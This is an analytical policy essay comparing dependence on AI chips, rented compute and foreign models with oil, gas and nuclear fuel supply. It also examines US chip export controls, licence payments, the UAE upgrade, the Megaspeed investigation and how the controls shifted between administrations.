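The most important difference for security is that oil importers depend on a continuous flow, because each barrel can be burned only once, while a data center's chips are a stock that can keep working for years after the last delivery. Rented compute and access to a model are also flows, and customers cannot store them at all.

A hypothetical country imports all its oil, a million barrels a day, and owns 10% of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power. Its companies also rent compute abroad and use foreign models. Then all its foreign suppliers cut it off for a year.

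The country belongs to the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of 32 industrialised countries, which requires net importers to hold oil stocks worth at least 90 days of net imports. It therefore starts with 90 million barrels. For the chips, suppose that annual sales and the world stock both grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that new capacity has grown since 2024. If the world begins with 100 units of computing power, it has 250 a year later, while the country still has its 10:

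10 ÷ 250 = 4%

| Time since the cut-off | Oil reserve | Share of world computing power owned | Foreign models and rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 million barrels | 10% | Available |
| One day | 89 million barrels | 10% | Gone within hours |
| 90 days | None | 8% | None |
| One year | None | 4% | None |

The example assumes that no chips wear out, that the country neither makes nor smuggles any, that other buyers take the chips it would have bought, and that nobody cuts back on oil. The result also depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate the country's share would fall to 3.3%. If the stock grew 1.5-fold, the country would keep 6.7%. Smuggling would reduce the loss. At the original growth rate, the country would have to buy 15 units to hold its 10% share, and if it smuggled in a third of those, it would end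 the year with 6%.

In the first year of a chip embargo, a hospital that runs its own model on its own chips would only miss out on better models. A laboratory trying to match the best foreign developers would be in serious trouble. A chip embargo is therefore a reasonable way to hold back a rival, but it is poorly suited to forcing a policy change within a month. Cutting off access to models works fast enough for coercion, but a customer with a tested substitute can recover quickly.

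IAPS cites the American oil embargo of 1941 as a success for the Allies because it limited Japan's war effort. But the embargo also gave Japan's leaders a deadline, since they had oil for about two years at most. Within months they attacked Pearl Harbor and went to war for the oilfields to the south. A country cut off from new chips has no fixed date when its existing computers will stop working, so it should feel less pressure to fight. Its leaders may still see a deadline, however, if their share of computing power is falling and they believe the next few years of AI will settle the balance of power.

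### Weaponized interdependence

Oil exporters rarely control what other exporters do, whereas the United States can restrict chips that a Taiwanese company makes with Dutch machines. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed a theory of this kind of power. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines their central term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how it arises:

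1. Networks of trade, finance and information tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other members.
2. A government has legal authority over a hub and the domestic institutions to give it orders.
3. The government can use the hub to gather information about everyone who relies on it, which they call the panopticon effect, or to cut somebody off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

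Farrell and Newman tested the theory on two networks. In financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut other states out, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information from the hubs without asking its allies, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states out. Economic size alone does not explain the difference, because the same country had different powers over the two networks.

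Chips fit the theory well. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are hubs, and the foreign direct product rule gives American officials some authority over all three. The Remote Access Rule adds a panopticon effect, because suppliers have to find out who rents a data center's chips and officials see the answers in licence applications. Models are a less settled case. The June 2026 directive was an attempt to cut foreigners off from an online service, which the United States lacked the institutions to do in 2019. The directive's legal basis is still in doubt.

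Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, earlier theorists of interdependence, worried less about hubs. They argued that networks can have several hubs, that dependence usually runs both ways, and that unequal positions even out as others fill the gaps. China's rare earth controls support their point about mutual dependence, and Huawei's growth gives some support to their point about gaps. But Huawei has had years to fill this gap and still produces a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power, so the correction is too slow for an importer to plan its security around.

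### Three energy shocks

A chip export licence can single out one company by name, but Arab oil exporters couldn't single out two countries in 1973. That October they banned sales to the United States and the Netherlands over their support for Israel, and also reduced total production. The bans largely failed because oil companies sent Arab oil to other customers and other oil to the two targets. The production cuts succeeded, but they hurt all the exporters' customers. At the worst point they removed about 9% of the oil available outside the communist countries, and the price roughly quadrupled.

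Russia could choose its targets more precisely in 2022 because it sent most of its gas to Europe by pipeline. It had supplied around 40% of the European Union's gas and cut off most of that within the year. The European gas price peaked in August at more than ten times its usual level of a few years earlier. European countries got through the winter by importing liquefied gas by ship and using about 13% less gas over the year. Germany opened its first floating import terminal that December, less than a year after the invasion of Ukraine.

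The largest disruption came after war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. According to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), traffic fell from around 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million in March, April and May. The drop equalled about a sixth of the previous year's world demand. The North Sea benchmark price reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, more than double its prewar level.

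Several things kept the shortage from being worse:

- Owners of stored oil drew down their stocks by 3.8 million barrels a day on average. IEA members agreed in March to release 400 million barrels, from emergency stocks that the IEA (2026) put at over 1.2 billion.
- Saudi Arabia raised exports from its Red Sea port of Yanbu from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day, using a pipeline that avoids the strait.
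- American, Brazilian and Kazakh producers, among others, pumped more.
- Consumers used less, and China cut its crude imports by 40% between February and May after months of stockpiling.

This was partly luck, because the market had a large surplus when the war began. Still, Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) reported in November that the IEA expected supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter, despite continuing attacks on tankers. Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026) noted that the recovery was uneven, with Gulf exports still 26% below pre-war levels and European diesel prices 77% above them.

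### What a blockade of Taiwan would cost

No other supplier could replace Taiwan's chip exports. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated the damage from losing them in two scenarios, a year-long Chinese blockade and a war between China and the United States. For the blockade, it removed Taiwan's share of world capacity, which it put at 62% for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. It assumed that industries using those chips would cut output by about as much, since one missing part can stop a production line. It then added the effects of higher tariffs and falling share prices.

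A confidential study for the American chip industry, which the consultancy McKinsey began in 2022 and Mickle has seen, came to a gloomier result for both countries:

| Scenario | World output | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| US–China war, first year (Bloomberg Economics) | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips (industry study) | Not reported | −11% | −16% |

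The estimates for the United States differ by a factor of more than three, so they are only rough. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks, whereas the industry study estimated that those of many of the largest American technology companies would last several months. Assuming that output falls in proportion to chip supply seems too pessimistic for a whole year, because manufacturers would redesign some products and save scarce chips for the most valuable ones. On the other hand, the war scenario leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral exports. Bloomberg's economists don't expect a blockade to last a year, and they consider both scenarios unlikely for now.

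ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, cites a figure that sounds much milder, a 59% rise in American logic chip prices after a major disruption. A price estimate is most useful if buyers can still find chips. If they can't, a carmaker with unfinished cars would pay far more than 59% extra for the missing chip, and the price is a poor measure of the damage.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production vary with the year and with which chips count as advanced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that 97% of high-end chips come from the island and that a blockade would be "an economic apocalypse". Rhodium Group, a research firm, gives 92% for chips below 10 nanometers, and Bloomberg gives 62%, based on 2024 capacity data. All three figures are far above the share of world oil that passed through the Strait of Hormuz.

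Carmakers need new chips for every car they build, while cloud companies can keep running AI services on the chips they already have. In a blockade, car factories and phone makers would have to stop, but existing AI services would continue and the AI industry would mainly lose its growth. That could still do a lot of harm, because investors have already paid for that growth. Bloomberg's economists warn that a crash in AI shares could make the damage worse than they modelled.

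Unlike an embargo on one country, a blockade would stop nearly everyone's chip supply at once, so the country in the example would keep a share of computing power close to 10%. Chinese factories that don't depend on Taiwan could keep making chips, but at Huawei's current output this would raise China's share only a little, and China would suffer a deeper recession than America.

### Gas, nuclear fuel and airliners

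Rented compute and foreign models resemble pipeline gas more than oil, because the supplier can cut off a chosen customer, and the customer cannot simply buy the same thing on a world market. But Europe had gas in storage when Russia reduced supplies, while a model's users have nothing in reserve unless they hold a model of their own. They can switch suppliers more easily than gas customers, though, since connecting software to a different model can take hours or weeks and doesn't require building an import terminal.

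Nuclear fuel resembles the chip supply chain in other ways. Four groups of companies, one of them Russian, enrich nearly all the world's reactor fuel. Manufacturers make fuel assemblies for particular reactors, so eastern European power companies with Soviet-designed reactors needed years to move away from Russian suppliers. A reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gives its owner time to respond to a supply cut.

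Chips come from even fewer suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use good on the international nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield proposes a bargain modelled on nuclear treaties, in which states could import the best chips only if they accepted safety rules backed by inspections. Having so few suppliers makes this easier to enforce at the point of sale. The bargain would not cover models that anyone can download, which have no nuclear equivalent.

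Data centers don't use up their chips the way reactors use up fuel. An airliner may be the closest comparison for a chip that its user owns. After Western governments banned sales of aircraft and parts to Russia in 2022, Russian airlines lost access to new planes and the manufacturers' support, but they kept flying hundreds of Boeing and Airbus jets, partly with spares bought through other countries. Unlike a ten-year-old airliner, though, a ten-year-old AI chip is no longer competitive.

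### Where AI depends on energy

AI chips need a continuous supply of electricity to run. In January 2026 the power capacity of the world's AI data centers was comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The Pax Silica declaration predicts that AI will drive demand for energy and critical minerals.

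This gives energy exporters a way into the AI industry, which helps explain the Emirati data centers. It also means a country could own all its chips and still lose its computing power in a gas crisis. In the example, the country's chips keep running for the full year only if its power stations don't use the fuel its suppliers have cut off.

Taiwan's chip production depends on imported energy. The island imports nearly all its energy, generates close to half its electricity from natural gas and keeps only about eleven days of liquefied gas in reserve. A blockade could therefore cut power to the chip factories and stop production without an attack on the factories themselves. Larger gas tanks in Taiwan might protect the rest of the world's chip supply more cheaply than some of the new factories elsewhere, at least against a short blockade.

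### Stockpiles, buyers' clubs and sharing

Stockpiling AI chips would work less well than stockpiling oil. A reserve of 10,000 H200s would cost about $270 million, at about $27,000 each, and would fall further behind newer chips every month. A government would do better to use the chips and write contracts that let it take over some of the capacity in an emergency. Public data centers could serve researchers in normal times and run models for hospitals and ministries during a cut-off.

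Stockpiles make more sense for the older chips in cars and weapons, because manufacturers use them up and their designs change slowly. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* suggests that the Pentagon buy key chips for important weapons years in advance, possibly for a weapon's whole life. It also proposes a 25% tax credit on chip inventories above 45 days for companies that build chips into their products. The credit would subsidise some stocks that companies meant to hold anyway, but it would directly address the shortage that stops factories first.

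Buyers' clubs are less useful for AI chips than for gas, where importers can make several sellers compete. Nvidia already has more orders than it can fill, so governments that jointly threatened to buy elsewhere would have little leverage. A club could be more useful as a guaranteed customer. Mickle describes how new American factories stalled because companies would not commit to buying chips that cost over 25% more, and nobody would build the factories without those commitments. Governments could break that deadlock by jointly promising to buy from a second source, if they were willing to pay the higher price for years.

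Compute should be easier to share than oil. A tanker takes weeks to reach an ally, but a data center in Finland could start serving a Polish hospital the same day. The IEA's founding agreement contains a formula for sharing oil when members lose 7% of their supply, but members have never used it, preferring to release stocks together. Nuclear powers and importers have a smaller scheme, a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that sells at market prices to eligible countries whose normal supply has failed. A few allied governments could do something similar with reserved data center capacity.

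But such a bank could not lend out a closed frontier model, because only the developer has the weights. IEA members protect each other with oil they already own, mostly against decisions by non-members. In June 2026 an ally made the decision, and users had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore prioritize negotiated access guarantees over pooled regional computing. A guarantee might promise hospitals and power companies in allied countries thirty days' notice, longer than the eighteen-day suspension of Fable. American officials would probably want an exception for urgent threats, which is how they described the threat in June.

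## Security controls exchanged for money, trade terms or political support

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Four months later President Trump set a 25% charge on sales of more powerful chips. His administration also suspended a rule against subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of a trade truce, and eased chip exports to the United Arab Emirates after the country gave military support and promised investments. If a chip in the wrong hands endangers Americans, it isn't obvious how a payment or a promise makes the export acceptable.

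There are at least three ways to understand such a bargain:

- A price can offset the harm. If Nvidia had to pay for inspectors who visited the buyer's data center every month, the payment would make the sale less dangerous.
- A concession can buy a larger security gain. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the deal that got Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The missiles in Turkey had some military value, but he gained more than he gave up.
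- A government can give up some security for something unrelated, such as revenue, soybean sales or a political favour. The country may still come out ahead, but officials can't defend the bargain as protection.

### Payments for chip licences

When the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the company told investors that officials were worried about the chip ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders. The government reversed the decision in July, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of a deal to get rare earth magnets from China. Carmakers and arms makers need those magnets, so the US arguably made this concession for a security gain.

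Trump added the 15% share of revenue a month later, so the magnets can't explain it. He said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. He also called the H20 obsolete, which would leave little reason to restrict it. If the chip could still strengthen a Chinese supercomputer, taking a share of the revenue would not prevent that.

The payment also had legal problems. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution bars any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court treated a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo as a tax under that clause, because the charge depended on the value of the goods rather than on the service the exporter received. A 15% share of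 revenue seems even harder to defend as a fee for a service. But an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China is not exported from an American state, so the ban on licence fees is probably the stronger objection.

Nobody had to settle the matter, because the government had published no rule requiring the payment when Nvidia reported its results that August, and Chinese officials were already discouraging purchases.

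The administration found a safer legal approach for the H200. In January 2026 Trump used Section 232, the law behind the steel duties, to put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, exempting those that stay in American data centers. Warner Norcross + Judd's *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs* describes this tariff alongside the new export route to China. Exporters pay the tariff when they import the chips into the United States for the required testing.

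The charge is formally a duty on imports, which the Constitution allows. But it is a strange use of Section 232, because that law is for imports that threaten national security, and these chips enter the country only because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires it. A court might also find that the charge is in effect a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. Nvidia is in the best position to sue, but it has little reason to challenge the arrangement that lets it sell the chips.

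The rates are not proportional to the security risk either. At the reported price of about $27,000, the charge on an H200 comes to $6,750. An H20 sold for roughly $12,000, so a 15% charge would have been $1,800. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), but the charge is less than four times as high. The government charges less per unit of computing power for the chip that worried it more. The rate is also the same for every approved buyer, however risky.

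If H200 sales help American security by taking customers from Huawei, as supporters can argue, the government should want more of them, but a 25% charge discourages sales. If the sales are harmful, the charge reduces the harm only by making the chips more expensive. The testing and the checks on buyers do address the danger, but officials could have required both without collecting any money, so the payments are best understood as revenue. That revenue was slow to arrive. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold no H200s in China by 24 February.

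On the day Trump announced the H200 policy, prosecutors in Texas announced a case against two businessmen accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) quotes the US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, as saying that the network "threatens our Nation's security". The government can legally allow licensed sales while prosecuting smugglers, but the two are consistent as security policy only if the checks on licensed buyers work.

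### The affiliates rule and the truce

The clearest trade of one security interest for another involved the September 2025 "affiliates rule", which covers companies owned by blacklisted firms. Officials add together the stakes of different blacklisted owners. In an example from the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), a company is restricted because two blacklisted firms own 30% and 20% of it. Control through board seats alone does not count. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule closed "a significant loophole", and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said such loopholes had enabled exports that undermined national security.

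Six weeks later the bureau reopened the loophole by suspending the rule for a year. The suspension was part of a truce that the presidents had agreed on in South Korea on 30 October, under which China also suspended its October controls on rare earths, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

Like the magnet deal, the exchange plausibly protected supplies that American factories need. But China announced its October controls ten days after the affiliates rule. If they were a response to that rule, the United States gave up a new control to get back roughly what it had in September.

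The United States also gave up more than the deal seems to have needed. The suspension applies to affiliates of listed companies from every country, not only China (Hill, 2025, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule*). For example, it benefits a listed Russian company's subsidiary in Turkey, although Russia gave nothing in return. The truce also included Chinese purchases of American soybeans, so the two governments negotiated a security measure together with farm exports.

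Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox News that when the year ran out, "We'll get another delay, another roll," as quoted in The New Republic's *Scott Bessent Reveals Trump’s Infuriating China Trade Plan*. In September 2026 he announced a two-month extension, and in November the bureau moved the rule's return to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the bureau gave no substantive reason and did not consider the public comments on the rule.

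China matched the extension. Among other things, it continued to suspend a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, according to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026). They include Sierra Nevada Corporation, a military contractor, and Saronic, which makes unmanned boats. Their Chinese suppliers still have to apply for permission.

This is therefore a concession for a security gain, though perhaps a small one. Its value depends on how the United States uses the truce. If mines and magnet factories open outside China during that time, China's threat will weaken and the bureau can restore the rule at less risk. If the two governments only keep renewing the truce, listed companies can keep buying through subsidiaries and China can still cut off the minerals.

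### The Emirati upgrade

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into Country Group A:5, which it generally reserves for close allies and partners. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cites Emirati commitments to prevent diversion and to match investments in American AI infrastructure. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), adds that Emirati direct investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion.

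Most companies in the UAE still need a licence for advanced chips. The bureau went out of its way to keep that requirement, which would otherwise have lapsed when the country changed groups. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the recipients that no longer need one:

- government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
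- the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, which must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list.

Other companies can apply through a process that the National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls undefined.

The military support is a security gain, and better Emirati export controls reduce the danger from the chips themselves. Making G42 an American company would give American courts firmer jurisdiction over it, but would not change who can log in to a server in Abu Dhabi.

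The investment is harder to justify as a security measure. More data centers in the United States might lengthen the American lead, but they would not stop a chip in Abu Dhabi from serving a Chinese customer. The UAE also did not need the upgrade to get chips. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that officials had already licensed up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on strict security and reporting terms. In July the UAE mainly gained the ability to buy chips without officials reviewing each sale.

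In the rule, the bureau also says it "intends to favorably review" applications for exports to MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. This amounts to a promise about applications it may not have seen.

The November 2026 rule on rented compute left this arrangement largely in place. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists five countries whose companies newly need licences for advanced chips, and the UAE is not among them. A company in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a licence for chips that G42 can import freely. The bureau chose the five for their diversion risk, although it had warned in July that smugglers could exploit the UAE's trade routes.

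G42 is still subject to part of the new rule, because under the July text a place on the approved list does not override end-use controls, which include the threshold for rented compute. The upgrade, then, is partly a return for military help, partly a reward for better controls, and partly a trade for investment.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, grew its assets about ninetyfold in a year, to almost $3 billion in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. American investigators suspected it of helping Chinese companies get advanced Nvidia chips illegally. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by late November 2026.

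The early dates below come from a joint statement the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November, as summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The dates from autumn 2025 to 5 November 2026 come from anonymous officials who spoke to Axios, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* and Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*.

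| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | American agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang; Nvidia puts it on a "no sell" list |
| Autumn 2025 | White House and intelligence officials start pressing Lutnick to act |
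| May 2026 | Lutnick receives a memo from Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the security concerns; Trump approves action against chip diversion |
| August and 5 November 2026 | Trump approves action again |
| 13 November 2026 | Bessent complains in public |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |

Bessent objected that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes him as saying that Commerce "has the pen". He also said Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", which is hard to reconcile with the H200 licences. Commerce denied a report that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting on 5 November.

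The dispute became public because of a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after news reports that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and had left Megaspeed in 2025. American officials suspect her of spying for China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that China calls the accusation groundless and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, after Trump called in to its meeting.

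Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed" listing Megaspeed because otherwise "you could have a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. Commerce also delayed listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, and it added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision, according to Reuters' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

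Avoiding a new cut-off of minerals would be a legitimate security reason for waiting. But China is not known to have promised anything in return for Megaspeed staying off the list, so the United States may have received nothing for this concession. Investigators' usual reason for delay, that a listing would alert the suspect, is also weak here, because agents had visited the company and questioned its chief executive in June 2025.

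Nvidia's own ban on Megaspeed was a poor substitute. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, says the company kept buying chips afterward. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce has not said whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The joint statement did mention 17 people charged in six other smuggling investigations, so officials were enforcing the controls elsewhere.

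HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that McGuire also dismissed the eventual listing as having "ZERO effect" because it left out the special provision for foreign-made products. That seems too strong for the best AI chips, which American rules already cover wherever they are made, but the objection is more convincing for weaker foreign-made hardware.

### Controls as leverage

Defenders of these bargains generally argue that controls give the United States leverage, which serves security. A government can get something in return for a control only if it is able to lift it. The truce is the best evidence for this argument, since China suspended its mineral rules.

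This defence works well for sanctions, which are meant to change another government's behaviour and give it little reason to change if nobody will lift them. Most chip controls, however, are meant to keep a capability from the PLA, and lifting them defeats that purpose. If officials want something to bargain with, rented access to chips is safer to offer than the chips themselves, because they can withdraw it.

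A government that trades away a security control may still think the threat is serious. Kennedy agreed to remove the missiles in Turkey because he wanted the ones in Cuba gone more, which didn't show that the missiles in Turkey were useless. Critics reply that allies and courts will see such a trade as evidence that the threat was never serious, and their argument is much stronger when the government gets only money. If Nvidia sold China all 890,000 H200s that CNAS estimated the cap would allow, the tariff would raise about $6 billion, less than 1% of annual American military spending. Officials who accept that bargain must think the sales either help security or do it little damage.

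Suspicions of political favour are harder to test. Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is Trump's biggest ally in tech* reports that Huang said in October 2025 he was proud to help pay for Trump's new White House ballroom. The H200 decision came six weeks later. MGX used a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment in 2025, a year before the bureau promised MGX's applications a favourable review. No public evidence shows that either payment affected a licensing decision. But officials make these decisions case by case and mostly in private, so they can also offer sceptics little evidence that political favour played no part.

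Among legal proceedings, the record could matter most in China's pending WTO case. China's lawyers could cite the 25% charge, the soybeans and Trump's remarks on Megaspeed to argue that the United States fails the *Russia* panel's good-faith test. The United States could correctly answer that the original 2022 controls were not tied to any payment or concession, and argue that later bargains do not show what officials believed in 2022.

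Allies can draw conclusions without a tribunal's ruling. Some European politicians already see a double standard in the treatment of ASML and Nvidia, and they can also point out that the US government collects a quarter of the price of Nvidia's H200 sales.

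## Whether the interests stay the same when governments change

Deals like the H200 tariff and the Emirati upgrade may be one president's habit. If so, allies and chip companies could wait for the next president, provided they know which parts of American policy will last. At least four parts can change separately:

1. the rival that officials want to hold back;
2. the harm they fear from it;
3. the things they control, such as chips, machines or model weights;
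4. the instrument, such as a blacklist, a licence or a tariff.

The interest consists of the rival and the harm, and the other two are means. A government that replaces a blacklist with a licensing requirement may still be worried about the same missiles. A government may also keep refusing to export the same chip while its concern shifts from missiles to market share. In that case the interest has changed, though exporters would notice no difference.

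### From Huawei to countrywide controls

The first Trump administration mostly restricted individual companies. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, citing Huawei's indictment on charges of breaking American sanctions on Iran. That October it listed 28 more Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek, over the repression of Uighurs in Xinjiang. When it listed the foundry SMIC in December 2020, it cited military-civil fusion, which later became a reason for the countrywide chip controls.

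The same administration adapted the foreign direct product rule to target Huawei. From May 2020 the rule covered chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. In August the bureau extended it to almost any chip bound for Huawei that foreign factories made with such equipment.

The administration had to rely on persuasion for lithography machines. It could generally claim authority over a Dutch machine going to China only if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of its value. Reuters reported in January 2020 that ASML's EUV machine didn't meet that threshold, so American officials pressed the Dutch government until the export licence lapsed. The MATCH Act would remove this obstacle by making any controlled American content enough to claim authority.

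President Trump treated some of these measures as negotiable. In 2018 he lifted a ban on American supplies to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, after about three months and a $1 billion fine. Six weeks after the Huawei listing, during trade talks with Xi Jinping, he said American companies could sell to Huawei again. Huawei stayed on the list, but some suppliers got licences.

President Biden's officials kept Huawei and SMIC on the list and added controls on China as a whole. The preambles of the main rules, along with the bureau's announcements, show how each layer changed:

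| Layer | First Trump administration | Biden administration | Second Trump administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Huawei, SMIC and other listed Chinese organisations | China as a whole, with other embargoed countries | The same countries |
| Harm feared | Sanctions evasion, repression in Xinjiang, help to the PLA | Chinese military modernisation and surveillance; later also a strong Chinese chip industry | Loss of technological superiority; weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and upset military balances |
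| Things controlled | American goods and many foreign-made chips for listed companies; EUV machines | AI chips, their memory, chipmaking equipment, some model weights | AI chips, compute rented abroad and, for eighteen days, two models |
| Instrument | Entity List, foreign direct product rule, diplomatic pressure | Presumption of denial, performance thresholds, country caps | Case-by-case review, tariffs, checks on data center customers, bilateral deals |

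The rival changes least when governments change, although officials do not always name it. In 2024 BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". When BIS (2026) announced the Remote Access Rule, its press release did not mention China and referred instead to "countries subject to U.S. export restrictions". ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump left for Asia the day the rule came out and expected to meet Xi there, so tact is a likely explanation for the omission.

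The stated harm has changed more, and it began to change before Biden left office. The 2022 controls were mainly about the Chinese military. By December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to impair China's domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The bureau cited technological superiority as its reason for the H200 rule in January 2026, then returned to citing weapons and cyberattacks that November.

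The definition of a controlled chip has hardly changed since October 2023. Greenberg Traurig notes that the Remote Access Rule did not change the technical parameters. Officials have made much larger changes to the rules on who may buy these chips.

The United States still penalizes companies under some measures from Trump's first term. Bosch's illegal shipments to Huawei began in September 2020, a month after the bureau widened the Huawei rule, and continued until September 2024. The second Trump administration settled the case in June 2026. The Huawei rule has therefore lasted through two changes of president.

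### What became of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The older controls on China stayed in place, according to Mondaq. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, because Huawei had probably obtained them without the necessary licences. The Trump administration was easing its policy towards friendly countries while tightening it towards China.

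It was unclear what would come next. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possibilities, including a stricter worldwide system without tiers, targeted controls on Southeast Asia and separate deals with individual governments. The administration chose the last two. It formally replaced the Diffusion Rule eighteen months later, in November 2026:

| Part of the Diffusion Rule | Position after November 2026 |
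|---|---|
| Worldwide reach over foreign-made AI chips | Survives |
| Licence exception for companies that make AI chips | Survives |
| Limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | Survive from the 2023 rules, with new limits on rental |
| Threshold of 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | Gone; a new threshold of 12 million TPP has a different purpose |
| Country tiers and caps | Gone |
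| Control on model weights | Gone |
| Approval scheme for trusted data centers | Gone |

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) presents the Remote Access Rule as a sequel to the AI Diffusion Rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) also treats it as a replacement, but notes that the old rule's threshold exempted small orders by any customer, while the new one counts only computing power provided to companies from China and the other embargoed countries.

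Under the Diffusion Rule, a Polish data center with no Chinese customers would have faced limits simply because it was in Poland. Now it can generally buy chips without a licence, though its supplier will ask who its customers are. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries where all buyers of advanced chips need a licence, except some American companies and approved Emirati ones. The new rule therefore continues the old one's approach to restricting China but not its treatment of most allies.

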